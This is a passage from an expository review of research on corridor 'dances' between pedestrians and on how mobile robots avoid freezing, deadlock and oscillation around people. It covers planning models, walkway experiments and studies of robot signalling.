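If the person instead makes the whole correction, the shares add up to 1.5. With up-to-date information, the two overshoot by half, then by a quarter in the other direction, and soon settle. If their information is one step old, each swing is larger than the last.

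A robot could watch how much of the accommodating the person does and do the rest, which works if the person's share is steady. But if both had been doing all of it and each now decides to leave it to the other, neither does any. Both notice this and go back to doing all of it, so their shares now oscillate instead of their steps.

### The argument that better prediction won't unfreeze a robot

A robot in a crowd may also freeze because it finds no safe move. In 2010, the usual explanation was that the robot's predictions were too imprecise. If a program extrapolates each person's movement, the area where that person might be grows with every second it predicts ahead, until the possible positions cover the whole room. The natural remedy was to predict people's movements more accurately.

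Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, took a different view of the problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the argument in full, and it has four premises:

1. The planning program predicts each person's path without allowing for any effect of the robot on that path.
2. It treats those predictions as fixed and looks for the robot path with the lowest expected cost, counting both length and the risk of hitting someone.
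3. The room stays the same size however many people enter it, so the predicted paths fill more and more of the space.
4. Exact predictions would not help, because the exact paths would fill the space too. Uncertainty only spreads them out further.

So even the best path keeps getting worse as the crowd grows. Above some density, the robot stops or makes a long and possibly dangerous detour. Trautman's example is a few people walking shoulder to shoulder towards a robot. Even if the program predicts exactly where each of them is going, it finds no gap, although they would gladly open one. In one run in a cafeteria, a robot moved so far out of people's way that it hit a wall.

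In the fourth premise, "exact" means knowing where people will walk, assuming the robot's choice doesn't affect them. A forecast that included their stepping aside would be more accurate still, so the argument is against predicting people first and planning the robot's path afterwards, not against good prediction. It also doesn't show how crowded a room must be before a robot freezes, which depends on the robot, the room and how much risk the program allows.

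The conclusion also applies to robots that don't stop completely. Sun and colleagues cite one study in which robots already performed three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots began to freeze only at 0.55. At the lower densities, a robot may creep forward too cautiously or push into the flow too fast.

### Planning for everyone at once

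Trautman's remedy drops the first premise. His program treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everybody's paths together. It begins with a separate prediction for each person and one for the robot. Then it goes through possible combinations of paths and lowers the probability of any combination in which two of them come close. For two paths a distance *x* apart at a given moment, it multiplies the probability by

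1 − α exp(−*x*²/2*h*²),

where *h* sets how far apart people like to stay and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. If α is 0.99, a combination that puts two people on the same spot keeps only a hundredth of its weight, while one that keeps them well apart loses almost nothing. The robot then follows its own part of the most probable combination. In the shoulder-to-shoulder example, the winning combination can be one in which the group parts and the robot goes through the middle.

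Trautman rejected a simpler model in which people react to whatever the robot does. This would also keep the robot from freezing, but relying on everyone to give way would make it obnoxious at best, and dangerous in a crowd.

He then tested the method in 488 runs in a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, also describes these runs. At crowd densities near one person per square metre, the most developed version performed about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This is good evidence that expecting people to make room helps a robot, at least among people who do make room. The runs all took place in one cafeteria where overhead cameras tracked everyone, so they are weaker evidence of how much help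 to expect elsewhere.

The method assumes that people will cooperate, but Trautman argues that observations eventually outweigh this assumption. The program initially predicts that someone in the robot's path will move. If they keep coming as the robot gets closer, the program comes to predict that they won't move, and the robot goes round them. Trautman saw this happen in the cafeteria. However, the robot needs enough time and room to act on the revised prediction, much as the half-share robot needed to see the pedestrian early.

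More recent trials strengthen the objection. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) measured how much responsibility people and robots each took for avoiding collisions in confined spaces at two sites. At both, the robot took significantly more than the people did. At one site, people were on average not even minimally cooperative, and the researchers suspect this was because the robot there was smaller and easier to ignore. They suggest that the unequal effort may explain why prediction models that assumed cooperation performed little or no better than the others.

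A person and a robot may also fail to coordinate when both are willing to cooperate. If they meet head-on, both passing on the left and both passing on the right may be equally probable. Each may then choose a different option, like Goyal and Janssen's players who each work out the best plan for the pair.

### Why symmetry can stop two robots dead

In Kish's corridor, a difference between the walkers eventually gets them past each other. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Why Does Symmetry Cause Deadlocks?*, prove that some differences don't help at all. They consider two robots on a straight line, each with its goal beyond the other. Each robot wants to head directly for its goal, at a speed proportional to the distance left. A safety rule, which engineers call a *control barrier function*, restricts how fast it can approach the other robot. If *D* is the distance between the robots and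 *D*<sub>s</sub> is the smallest distance allowed, let *h* = *D*² − *D*<sub>s</sub>². The rule is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive constant. The closer the robots get to the limit, the more slowly they are allowed to approach it. Each robot is responsible for half of this restriction, and within it picks the velocity closest to the one it wants.

The robots go through three phases. At first they are far apart and both drive freely. Then one of them, because it is faster or has further to go, reaches the point where the rule makes it slow down, while the other drives on as before. Finally the rule restricts both, and from then on the distance between them shrinks at a rate of

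γ(*D*² − *D*<sub>s</sub>²)/2*D*.

With a limit of one metre and γ equal to 1 per second, they approach each other at 0.75 metres per second when 2 metres apart, about 0.1 when 1.1 metres apart, and 0.01 when 1.01 metres apart. They creep towards the limit and stop there, short of their goals.

That formula doesn't include the robots' speeds or the distances to their goals. If one robot drives toward its goal much harder than the other, the difference changes only when each begins to slow down. Both always head straight forward, and the safety rule can only slow them. Nothing in the program produces the sideways movement they need to get past each other. The half share prevents collisions, as designed, but a difference between these two robots would help only if it moved them off the line.

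The theorem assumes that the robots are perfectly in line. Real robots never quite are, but in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), the same researchers describe three real robots that stopped in this way and stayed there until someone intervened. They also prove that three identical robots at the corners of an equilateral triangle will deadlock if each has to cross to the opposite side. Nudging the robots can free them but doesn't guarantee that they won't get stuck again, so Grover and colleagues designed a procedure that provably gets two or three robots out of the deadlock and to their goals. They left livelock out because their simulations never produced any oscillation.

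At a doorway that fits only one robot, a difference in speed does help, because the robots need to go through at different times. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) describes a program that predicts deadlock by comparing the direction from one robot to the other with the direction of their relative motion. If the two directions are nearly the same, the situation is close to symmetrical, and the robots change speed before they get stuck.

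While the slower robot covers the distance *d* to the gap, the faster one must cover *d* plus its own length *l* to clear it, so it needs to be about 1 + *l*/*d* times as fast. If the gap is at least one robot length away, twice the speed is enough. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) uses the same factor of two and keeps the change of speed as small as possible. This assumes that one robot is already slightly faster. If their speeds are equal, or if each robot measures itself as the faster one, something else has to decide which of them speeds up.

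### When the parties can't stop in time

People who dodge the same way in a corridor can usually stop within a step. A car at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 12 metres to stop, even with hard braking, and each failed attempt to get out of the way leaves less room. Kish warned that oscillation could cause serious collisions between autonomous vehicles or between aircraft on autopilot.

Johnson calls the version that ends in a crash a *colliding reciprocal dance*. He starts from a planning method in which vehicles don't need to predict each other well. Each one only has to keep a *stopping path*, which is enough free space to stop without entering the space that anyone else might need to stop. A vehicle about to lose its last stopping path has to brake. If two vehicles keep misjudging each other, they will repeatedly brake and set off again, which is a nuisance but safe. They can crash if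 a vehicle's program underestimates the space it needs to stop, because it then starts braking too late.

Johnson demonstrated this in a driving simulator. The driver, acting as if asleep or looking at a phone, held the throttle fully open while the car approached a stationary cyclist, so only the collision-avoidance system could slow it down. The system used a simplified model of the car that assumed 90 per cent of its real braking power, which should have left a margin. Near the cyclist, the car's speed rose and fell as the system braked, released the brakes and braked again, and then the car hit the cyclist.

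Two changes each prevented the crash. The first was to assume only 80 per cent of the real braking power, but the car still approached fast and braked hard at the end. The second, *constraint tightening*, is Johnson's preferred method, and it limits what the car may do more strictly as it gets closer. This let the car drive faster for most of the way than the 80 per cent setting did, and then kept it slow and at a safe distance.

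The cyclist never moved in these trials, and the driver wasn't trying to avoid anyone. The back-and-forth was between the driver's throttle and the car's safety system. The trials therefore show how an error about stopping distance can turn repeated braking into a crash, but not how often two vehicles would crash when both are trying to give way.

### What later work has kept and replaced

Robot designers still use reciprocal avoidance. Its best-known descendant, *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance* (ORCA), dates from 2011. For each neighbour, ORCA draws a straight line through the diagram of possible velocities and allows only those on one side of it. A computer can then find the best permitted velocity very quickly, even with many neighbours. However, according to *NH-TTC*, the lines also rule out many safe velocities, so a robot in a tight space can be needlessly cautious. *Improved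 Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (2025) builds on the method but notes that reciprocal velocity obstacles assume perfect knowledge of everyone's position, size and velocity.

Researchers working on crowds have largely accepted that a robot should predict people's movements and plan its own path jointly. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the argument that perfect predictions of individuals are not enough. Later researchers have changed the account of how people cooperate.

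*Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) drops the assumption that people's preferences stay fixed during an encounter. Someone who prefers to pass on the left may stop caring which side they take once the other person starts to drift toward that side, so the method lets each party's range of acceptable paths change as they approach each other.

*SICNav* (2023) breaks the symmetry by treating the robot as the leader and people as followers. For each path the robot might take, the program predicts how nearby people would respond if they avoided collisions by ORCA's rules, and it uses those predictions to choose the robot's path. People in this model still look after their own interests, so it assumes less accommodation than the model Trautman rejected, in which everyone simply makes way. But the roles exist only in the robot's program, and a person who expects the robot to follow has no reason to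 act as a follower.

*Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) argues that earlier methods lack a rigorous model of cooperation, given that people and robots only watch each other and don't communicate. It models each of them as choosing independently among actions, with probabilities that are a best response to everyone else's. This removes the assumption that everyone follows one joint plan, but it doesn't guarantee that they will coordinate. In the mixed equilibrium of the corridor game, each walker picks either side with equal probability, so they clash half the time. Controllers based on opinion dynamics instead build up a robot's commitment to one side as the person approaches, and some researchers train robots to break ties.

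## Experiments with two people walking towards each other

A model of two walkers oscillates whenever its assumptions hold. Real people oscillate much less readily, so researchers who wanted to study it in a laboratory had to narrow the space, mark where people put their feet, or tell both walkers to go the same way.

### Setting off to the wrong side

Honma and colleagues knew of no earlier study of what causes the clash, so they built a short walkway to produce it. They recruited 17 same-gender pairs of students who were strangers to each other. The partners walked towards each other along marked footholds, looking at each other's faces and stepping to a beep in their headphones every half-second. After four steps the footholds ended in a free zone, where the walkers could pass each other however they liked.

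Each pair did eight versions of the task. The free zone was 20 or 200 centimetres long, the beeps reached the partners at the same time or 200 milliseconds apart, and the partners started on the same foot or on different feet. Neither knew which foot the other would start on. In a control task, the pairs repeated all eight versions after the experimenter had told each partner which side to take.

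The researchers counted a wrong-side movement when a walker moved to one side and then passed on the other. With 34 people and eight versions of the experiment, there were 272 chances for a wrong-side movement. The walkers made 57 when they chose freely and none when they knew their side in advance. They also spent longer in the free zone when they had to choose. No walkers touched each other in any trial.

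The figure of 57 in 272 counts each walker separately. There were 136 free encounters, and one or both walkers could go wrong in each, so the mistakes came from between 29 and 57 encounters, or 21 to 42 per cent. A movement counted if it exceeded the walker's usual sway, which averaged only 15 millimetres to each side, so a lean of a few centimetres was enough. Many of these mistakes may therefore have been much milder than the side-to-side dance people remember from corridors.

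### A by-product of moving together

Of the eight versions, the one that combined the long zone, simultaneous beeps and different starting feet produced the most hesitation, with more wrong-side movements and longer delays than any other. Synchronised steps also raised both measures on average across the versions, but neither zone length nor starting foot had a significant effect by itself.

Starting on different feet made things worse. The walkers face each other, so when Alice steps with her right foot and Bob with his left, both feet are on the same side of the corridor. Sato and colleagues, who accounted for the same factor in their own experiment, expected more clashes in this case because people tend to begin a sidestep with the foot on the side they are moving towards. Two synchronised walkers on different feet are therefore both ready to move towards the same wall at the same moment.

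In practice, the second walker moved an average of 509 milliseconds after the first, almost exactly the interval between beeps, so typically about one step later. Honma and colleagues attribute this to *entrainment*, in which one person's movement influences another's.

This is why they suggest that the clash may be a by-product of *joint action*, meaning activities in which people coordinate their movements in space and time. They cite experiments in which people in rocking chairs fell into a shared rhythm without trying to. The same tendency helps two people carry a table downstairs, but in a corridor it would make Bob follow Alice to the same side when he needs to go to the other.

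The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate copying. Bob might have picked his side before Alice moved and needed one more step to act on his choice, in which case he would set off half a second after her without having followed her. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to control Alice's first movement and check whether Bob goes the same way more often than he otherwise would.

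### Measuring both walkers at once

Sato and colleagues objected that adding up each walker's mistakes doesn't capture how the two affect each other from moment to moment. They wanted a measure taken from both paths together.

The study recruited 45 pairs in Germany: 15 of women, 15 of men and 15 mixed. The partners walked towards each other at their own pace along a taped lane 6 metres long. They could leave the centre line only in a free zone in the middle, which was 20 or 80 centimetres long. Each pair made 20 passes with each zone length, while 16 cameras tracked reflective markers all over their bodies.

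The measure comes from *cross-recurrence quantification analysis*. Roughly, a program searches for pairs of moments, no more than 150 milliseconds apart, when the two walkers were in nearly the same sideways position and moving the same way, while a collision was still possible. If it finds any, the trial counts as a mutual hesitation, and the proportion of matching moments gives its degree. The measure can detect two people who slow down and waver in front of each other without clearly changing sides, which a count of turns would miss. In the instructed calibration trials, the results closely matched a separate classification based on each person's walking direction.

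Mutual hesitation occurred in 78 of 849 usable trials (9.2 per cent) with the short zone and in 70 of 844 (8.3 per cent) with the longer one. The rate did not clearly rise or fall as the pairs repeated the task, so they didn't obviously learn to stop blocking each other, although they had few mutual hesitations to learn from.

### What walkers read in each other

The direction of the walkers' heads gave the earliest sign of a hesitation. Sato and colleagues measured the angle between the directions in which the two people were facing, counting face to face as zero. In trials without hesitation, their heads turned apart sooner. This difference appeared 0.43 seconds before the first walker moved aside in the short zone, and 0.31 seconds before in the longer one. In the longer zone, shoulders and hips also differed between the two kinds of trial, but only in about the last tenth of a second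 before the first walker moved aside.

The more directly the two people faced each other just before moving aside, the more they then hesitated. This held after the researchers allowed for walking speed, which foot each person led with, and whether one had entered the zone first.

These lead times depend on how the start of a sidestep is defined. The researchers timed it from when one walker was 22.7 centimetres off the centre line, and they acknowledge that this may be slightly late. Some head turns may therefore have come after the body began to move. The relationship between hesitation and head angle was also weak. Whether there was hesitation accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in average head angle during the last second.

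The result also doesn't show that facing straight ahead causes hesitation. A person who hasn't chosen a side has no reason to turn their head, so indecision could cause both the straight head and the clash. Sato and colleagues suggest testing this by hiding or altering the head of a virtual walker. They also speculate that two people who keep facing each other get drawn into ever deeper guesses about what the other will do, but say their data don't test this.

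Another experiment supports the idea that people read bodies more than eyes. As Sato and colleagues describe it, Hisashi Murakami and colleagues (2022) had people walk towards each other and avoid colliding while using a phone or wearing sunglasses. The phone made them coordinate less well, but the sunglasses did not. This fits the finding about heads, because sunglasses hide the eyes but leave the turn of the head visible. A phone user both sees less of the other person and, by keeping their head down, gives that person less to read.

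In an earlier experiment by Murakami's team, two groups of volunteers walked past each other while some of them looked at phones. Schirber's *Pedestrian Physics Walks Away with Two Ig Nobels* reports that the phone users had several run-ins and near collisions, and that people without phones also had difficulty getting through. Phone users may be harder to avoid than someone who holds their course, because they drift, or look up and react late. But a collision with someone who hasn't noticed anybody isn't caused by both people yielding, so these experiments are better evidence about how coordination works than about how the corridor dance starts.

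### Whether more room helps

The two walkway experiments seem to give different results on how much space makes people hesitate. Honma and colleagues found the most hesitation with a free zone of 200 centimetres. Sato and colleagues tried zones of 140 and 200 centimetres in a pilot study but dropped them because people resolved the conflict too easily.

| | Honma and colleagues | Sato and colleagues |
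|---|---|---|
| Pairs analysed | 17 | 44, after excluding one |
| Walking rhythm | set by beeps | the walkers' own |
| Free zone | 20 or 200 cm | 20 or 80 cm |
| What counted | moving to one side, then passing on the other | matching sideways positions and directions |
| How often | 57 of 272 chances per walker | 148 of 1,693 encounters |

Honma and colleagues argue that a longer approach gives people time to predict each other, and they can get it wrong. With only 20 centimetres, they suggest, people take the most obvious way past without deliberating. In Sato and colleagues' pilot, however, the extra room gave people a chance to work out how to pass before they were close.

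Both results could be right, because Honma's did not depend on length alone. The long zone made a difference only when beeps had synchronised the walkers' steps and both were stepping on the same side of the corridor. Sato's walkers kept their own rhythm, so they would have stepped that way only by chance. The two measures may also respond differently to the length of the zone. A longer zone gives walkers more room to lean slightly and then change their minds, which Honma would count. Sato's measure detects near-simultaneous matches and could miss some cases in which the second person sets off half a second later.

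Sato's main experiment doesn't settle whether the length of the zone affects hesitation. Hesitation was about equally common at 20 and 80 centimetres, but every pair did the 80-centimetre trials first, so practice may have hidden a difference. Sato mentions the pilot finding briefly to explain the choice of lengths, and gives no counts to compare with Honma's. A direct test would compare long and short zones with and without beeps, using the same measure throughout.

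### Why the dance is hard to reproduce

Sato and colleagues saw some hesitations, but another researcher couldn't reproduce the sidewalk dance. Holohan's *Researchers explain that awkward sidewalk dance we all do* reports that William Warren, a Brown University professor who studies how people walk, tried to recreate it in a laboratory and failed. The article doesn't describe his set-up, so his failure shows only that the dance is hard to produce on demand.

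According to Warren, two people occasionally move the same way by chance and then get stuck oscillating because each takes a while to adjust. Brett Fajen, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, adds that walkers can change direction only at certain moments, so someone who sees the other person step across can't respond at once. This is close to Kish's delay model, and it fits the gap of about one step in Honma's experiment. Even so, *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) maintained that no existing model described how the dance arises.

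Walkers who picked sides at random would clash in half their encounters, far more often than Sato and colleagues found. A shared habit of keeping to one side could account for much of the difference. Suppose each walker independently goes to their own right with probability *p*. They clash if one goes right and the other left, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For this to fall to 9 per cent, each would have to go right about 95 per cent of the time.

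People don't need such a strong habit of passing on one side if they also respond to each other. In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues, 2009), 40 volunteers walked in a corridor 1.75 metres wide in Bordeaux. Walkers had a slight preference for passing on the right when someone stood still in the middle, and a significantly stronger one when two people walked towards each other.

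The researchers conclude that mutual adjustment amplifies each person's small bias. This could happen if Alice drifts slightly to her right, leaving more room on Bob's right, and he responds by drifting that way too, which makes her choice easier. Responding to each other then helps the two walkers agree on a side, whereas in Kish's corridor it kept them from agreeing. The outcome depends on whether their first small movements are compatible, which a shared bias makes likely. Moussaïd and colleagues note that this bias can be to either side, since pedestrians in Japan prefer the left.

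### On ordinary pavements

The walkway experiments can show which circumstances make hesitation more likely, but their hesitation rates don't apply to a street. Honma's walkers took four steps over 80 centimetres at two steps a second, or 0.4 metres per second. Corbetta, Meeusen and colleagues (2018) found in *Physics-based modeling and data representation of pedestrian pairwise interactions* that people walking undisturbed through Eindhoven railway station most often went at about 1.29 metres per second. People in both walkway experiments also had to stay on a centre line until the last moment, whereas on a pavement they can move aside many metres earlier, before any conflict arises.

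Honma's synchronised steps may be unusual too. In *Robust spatial self-organization in crowds of asynchronous pedestrians*, Tomaru, Nishiyama and colleagues (2024) had groups of 24 people walk through each other in a wide corridor, sometimes with a metronome at the same tempo as Honma's beeps. Without it, their steps were no more synchronised than those of people paired at random from different trials. They moved sideways less and came closer to colliding when the metronome was on. The study compared the steps of people going the same way, so its evidence about oncoming strangers is indirect, but it suggests that two people meeting on a street would usually be in step only by coincidence.

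The station data give a better idea of how often avoidance goes badly wrong. Over about six months, overhead sensors recorded some five million paths, from which Corbetta and colleagues picked out 9,089 pairs of people who approached from opposite directions with nobody else nearby. People on a direct collision course moved apart and passed with an average of about 75 centimetres between their centres. In about 40 pairs, or roughly 1 in 230, the distance fell to half a metre or less, which the researchers treat as a bump.

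This is the rate of bumping, not of the corridor dance, which could be several times more common or rarer. Two people can dodge back and forth, stop and get past without touching, as Honma's pairs did, and two people can bump because neither was looking. The 9,089 pairs also include some who were already far enough apart to pass without moving aside, so the bumping rate among people heading straight for each other would be higher.

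Where only one person can pass at a time, differences between people, such as height, help to settle who waits. Stulp, Buunk and colleagues (2015), in *Human Height Is Positively Related to Interpersonal Dominance in Dyadic Interactions*, watched a narrow stretch of pavement outside a Dutch supermarket and saw 92 pairs try to enter it from opposite ends at exactly the same time. The observers agreed on who went first in each pair, but didn't record how long the two hesitated. Among the 46 same-sex pairs of visibly different heights, the taller person went first 67 per cent of the time.

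The observers knew what the study was about, and this could have influenced their judgement in close cases. But when members of the research team walked against the flow in a busy shopping street, people also gave way more often to the taller ones. Stulp and colleagues' statistical model predicted that 55 per cent of pedestrians would step aside for a woman 160 centimetres tall and 79 per cent for one of 183. Height is an unreliable way to break a tie, though. In a third of the pairs outside the supermarket, the shorter person went first, perhaps because they were slightly closer to the gap or the other person had stopped to wave them through.

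## Experiments with a person facing a robot or a driverless car

When two people's paths cross at right angles, one of them is usually slightly ahead and goes first. That person speeds up a little while the other slows down, so both widen the gap, and they rarely swap places. A robot could follow the same rule if people treated it as they treat each other.

### Giving up the lead to a robot

Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016), in *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, had seven volunteers walk across a gymnasium and through a gap between two high screens, which hid a wheeled robot that was about to cross their path. The robot was 1.42 metres tall, weighed 25 kilograms and drove straight on at 1.4 metres per second, whatever the walker did. The researchers measured each walker's speed and started the robot so that both would reach the crossing point at about the same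 time. At each moment, they calculated how close the two would come if neither changed speed or direction, and which would cross first.

The walker was on course to pass first in 174 of the 243 usable trials, but let the robot go first in 70 of those (40 per cent). Nobody who was on course to pass second went first. Swapping places took about twice as much adjustment as staying behind. The researchers suggest that the walkers gave way because they couldn't tell what the robot would do, had little experience of robots, and could see that this one was heavy enough to hurt their legs. This caution was strong among the seven people tested, but they are too few to show how common it is.

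The caution does no harm if the robot drives straight on, but it causes trouble if the robot is programmed on the assumption that people will share the work of avoiding a collision as they do with each other. Suppose Alice is on course to pass 0.3 metres in front of a robot, measured between their centres. Because the robot is behind, its program slows it down enough to add 0.6 metres to her lead. Alice gives way as the volunteers did, which typically took 0.9 metres off the lead. Her lead is now 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.9 = 0 metres, so she and the robot are due to arrive at the same moment. Vassallo and colleagues warned that the two adaptations could cancel out in this way.

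Two years later, the same researchers programmed the robot to follow the human rule and ran 279 trials with ten volunteers (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2018, *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*). When the walker came through the gap, the robot calculated who was ahead. Two metres before the crossing point, it steered behind a walker who was ahead, or in front of one who was behind. The original order held in 91 per cent of trials. Walkers who were on course to pass first gave up their lead in 22 of 166 trials, or 13 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the earlier experiment.

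In those 22 trials, the robot steered behind a person who was letting it go first, so both were giving way. Nobody got stuck, but the median passing distance was 0.71 metres, compared with more than a metre when the crossing order stayed the same.

The robot's behaviour may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers told the second group that the robot might adapt its path to theirs, but told the first group only that a moving obstacle might get in their way. Someone who expects a robot to make room has less reason to let it go first. The robot also relied on motion-capture cameras to determine who was ahead. With its own sensors, it might sometimes misjudge this when the difference is small, and give way at the same time as the walker.

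People may also have become more used to robots since then. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) compared recorded encounters in public spaces and found that people changed speed and direction around robots much as they did around each other. They left extra room for the robots, though, about 23 centimetres around the faster-moving one when the space wasn't crowded.

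### Signalling with a light or a turned head

When a person and a robot meet head-on, neither is ahead, so they need another way to decide who goes where. Robots that travel around the computer science building at the University of Texas at Austin kept coming to a stop face to face with people. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (Hart, Yedidsion and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of whether indicator lights would help.

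The researchers built a corridor 17.5 metres long and 1.85 metres wide out of office partitions, and deliberately set up a clash. People there usually pass on the right, so the robot always moved to its own left, into the path of anyone keeping right. It began to move across when the person was 2.75 metres away, too late for them to react to the movement itself. The person could avoid a clash only by understanding the light that had started flashing beforehand. The robot stopped if the person came within a metre, and the researchers counted this as a conflict.

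Hardly anyone understood the light, and 90 per cent of encounters ended in conflict. In another version, the robot first made a turn at the far end of the corridor, in view of the person, with its light flashing. Nobody explained the signal, but the conflict rate fell to 20 per cent, so one demonstration was enough to teach most people what the light meant. In a real building, the robot would have to recognise each newcomer and find an occasion to demonstrate the light before it was needed.

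In *Using Human-Inspired Signals to Disambiguate Navigational Intentions*, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tried a signal that people might already know. A screen on the robot showed an animated head that turned towards the side the robot was about to take. Each participant met the robot once. All 11 people who saw the unexplained light came into conflict with the robot, compared with 8 of the 16 who saw the head. Everyone had also come into conflict with it in an earlier pilot without any signal, so the light did no better than no signal. The head clearly helped, but with only 16 people, the true conflict rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. The researchers had excluded 11 of their 38 recruits because of software failures or departures from the procedure.

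The head may have turned too slowly. It started to turn when the person was 4 metres away and took 1.5 seconds to finish. At a normal walking pace, the person and the robot approach each other at just over 2 metres per second, so the robot began to change lanes about 0.6 seconds into the turn. The researchers suggest two other causes: the eyes didn't move separately from the head, and a face on a flat screen can seem to look at everyone.

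They also tested the cue between people. Two of the researchers walked towards passers-by in a university hallway while looking where they were going, looking the opposite way or looking at a phone, and a third recorded 220 encounters. The pair had trouble passing in 25 per cent of encounters when the researcher looked where she was going, 28 per cent when she looked at a phone, which gave no cue to her direction, and 48 per cent when she looked the opposite way. The observer could see where her colleagues were looking, which may have affected how she judged borderline cases, but the result agrees with Sato and colleagues' finding that walkers hesitated less often when their heads turned apart early.

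### Showing who goes first at a doorway

Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, looked for a movement that a robot could use to signal that people should go first. They filmed a robot approaching a doorway from the opposite direction to the viewer and giving way in five different ways: stopping abruptly, slowing down over the last metre, stopping and backing up 10 centimetres, turning away from the door, or turning towards the door twice, like someone waving another person through. They showed all five videos to 102 online participants and asked them who should go first.

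Viewers understood the robot most often when it backed up, with 85 per cent correctly answering that they should go first. The abrupt stop and the wave-like movement did worst, at 75 per cent, although the researchers had expected the wave-like movement to work best. Backing up also scored higher than stopping or slowing down on scales of trust and comprehension. One likely explanation is that a robot may stop for many reasons but has little reason to reverse unless it is making room.

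The robot gave way in all five videos, so a viewer who assumed robots always let people go first would have answered correctly every time. The percentages therefore probably overstate how well people read the movements. Even so, a quarter of viewers thought the stopped robot should go first, and at a real doorway they might have waited while the robot also waited.

The best movement also depends on the space. Backing up worked here because the doorway was to one side and the robot was not in the viewer's way. If the person wants to go where the robot is, a robot that reverses stays in their path. Hetherington and colleagues point to other studies in which the robot moved aside instead. They also ask how people behind a reversing robot would react.

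### Showing a side by moving early

A robot can also signal through the path it takes. Designers have usually tried to make a robot's destination obvious. In September 2026, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis argued in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that someone meeting a robot in a hallway cares less about where it is going than about which side it will pass on.

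Their program estimates how sure a pedestrian is of the robot's side and favours movements that increase this confidence early. With two possible sides, it puts the pedestrian's confidence in the correct one at

1/(1 + e<sup>−*D*/λ</sup>),

where *D* measures how much better the robot's path fits that side than the other, and λ is the pedestrian's inattention. If *D* is 1, an attentive person with a λ of 0.5 is 88 per cent sure, and a distracted one with a λ of 2 is only 62 per cent sure. The robot has to move further to one side to make the distracted person equally confident.

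Forty-five people each did five trials in a hallway 2 metres wide, carrying stickers back and forth while a robot came the other way. The robot used a different program in each trial. The researchers measured how long before the person and robot were closest the predicted gap between them rose above 80 centimetres and stayed there. They also estimated how much of the avoidance the robot did, and participants rated the robot's competence from 1 to 9.

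| What the robot's movement showed | Time before passing when the gap was settled | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The side on which they were already starting to pass | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| A side picked at random beforehand | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
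| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

Showing the destination did worst because, in a hallway, the destination is straight ahead. The robot showed it by driving down the middle, so people couldn't tell from its path which side to take.

The robot that picked a side at random ended up on the customary side in 51 per cent of encounters, against 76 per cent for the robot that showed nothing in particular. The random robot still settled the gap almost a second earlier, so in this hallway showing a clear side mattered more than choosing the customary one. But people liked the random choice less than the two adaptive programs, and some complained that the robot didn't adapt to them.

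Goyal and colleagues interpret a gap that settles early as a sign that people understood the robot sooner. But the gap depends on both parties' movements, so a robot that swerves early widens it even if the person has understood nothing. People's answers about whether they could quickly tell where the robot was heading didn't differ significantly between programs. The amount of unnecessary turning in their paths didn't either, so the study doesn't show that any of the programs prevented oscillation.

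A second group of 45 walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The gap settled 2.35 seconds before the closest point with the program that reinforced the emerging side, 1.78 seconds with the one that avoided the person's likely side, and 0.81 seconds with the one that showed nothing in particular. The researchers found no evidence for their prediction that clear movement would help distracted people more than attentive ones. The distracted group rated all three programs about equally, even though they moved more smoothly with the first program than with the third. Since the robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, about a third of the participants' pace, even people looking at a phone had plenty of time to avoid it.

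### Making the robot commit itself

All these signals require the robot to have chosen a side. When someone walks straight towards it and both sides are equally good, its program may provide no basis for choosing one. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, solved this with *opinion dynamics*, a method that makes indecision unstable.

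The robot's "opinion" is a number, *z*. It is positive if the robot favours its left, negative if it favours its right, and zero if it is undecided. The speed at which the opinion changes, written *ż*, is

*ż* = −*dz* + *u* tanh(α*z* + γ*h* + *b*).

The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero, with a strength set by *d*. The second term, which can push the opinion away from zero, combines the robot's current opinion, the direction in which the person is veering (*h*) and any built-in preference for one side (*b*). The weights α and γ set how much the opinion and the veering count. The function tanh limits the combined value to between −1 and 1. The robot's *attention*, *u*, multiplies this value and rises as the person approaches.

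Suppose the person walks straight at a robot with no built-in preference, so *h* and *b* are both zero. When *z* is small, tanh(α*z*) is almost equal to α*z*, and the equation becomes

*ż* ≈ (α*u* − *d*)*z*.

The bracket changes sign when *u* equals *d*/α, the critical level of attention. Any slight preference fades below that level, where the bracket is negative, and grows above it. In the head-on trials, *d* was 0.5 and α was 0.1, so the critical level was 5. With attention held at 4, a slight preference shrinks by about a tenth every second. With attention at 10, it grows by about 65 per cent a second at first, then levels off near 19 or −19.

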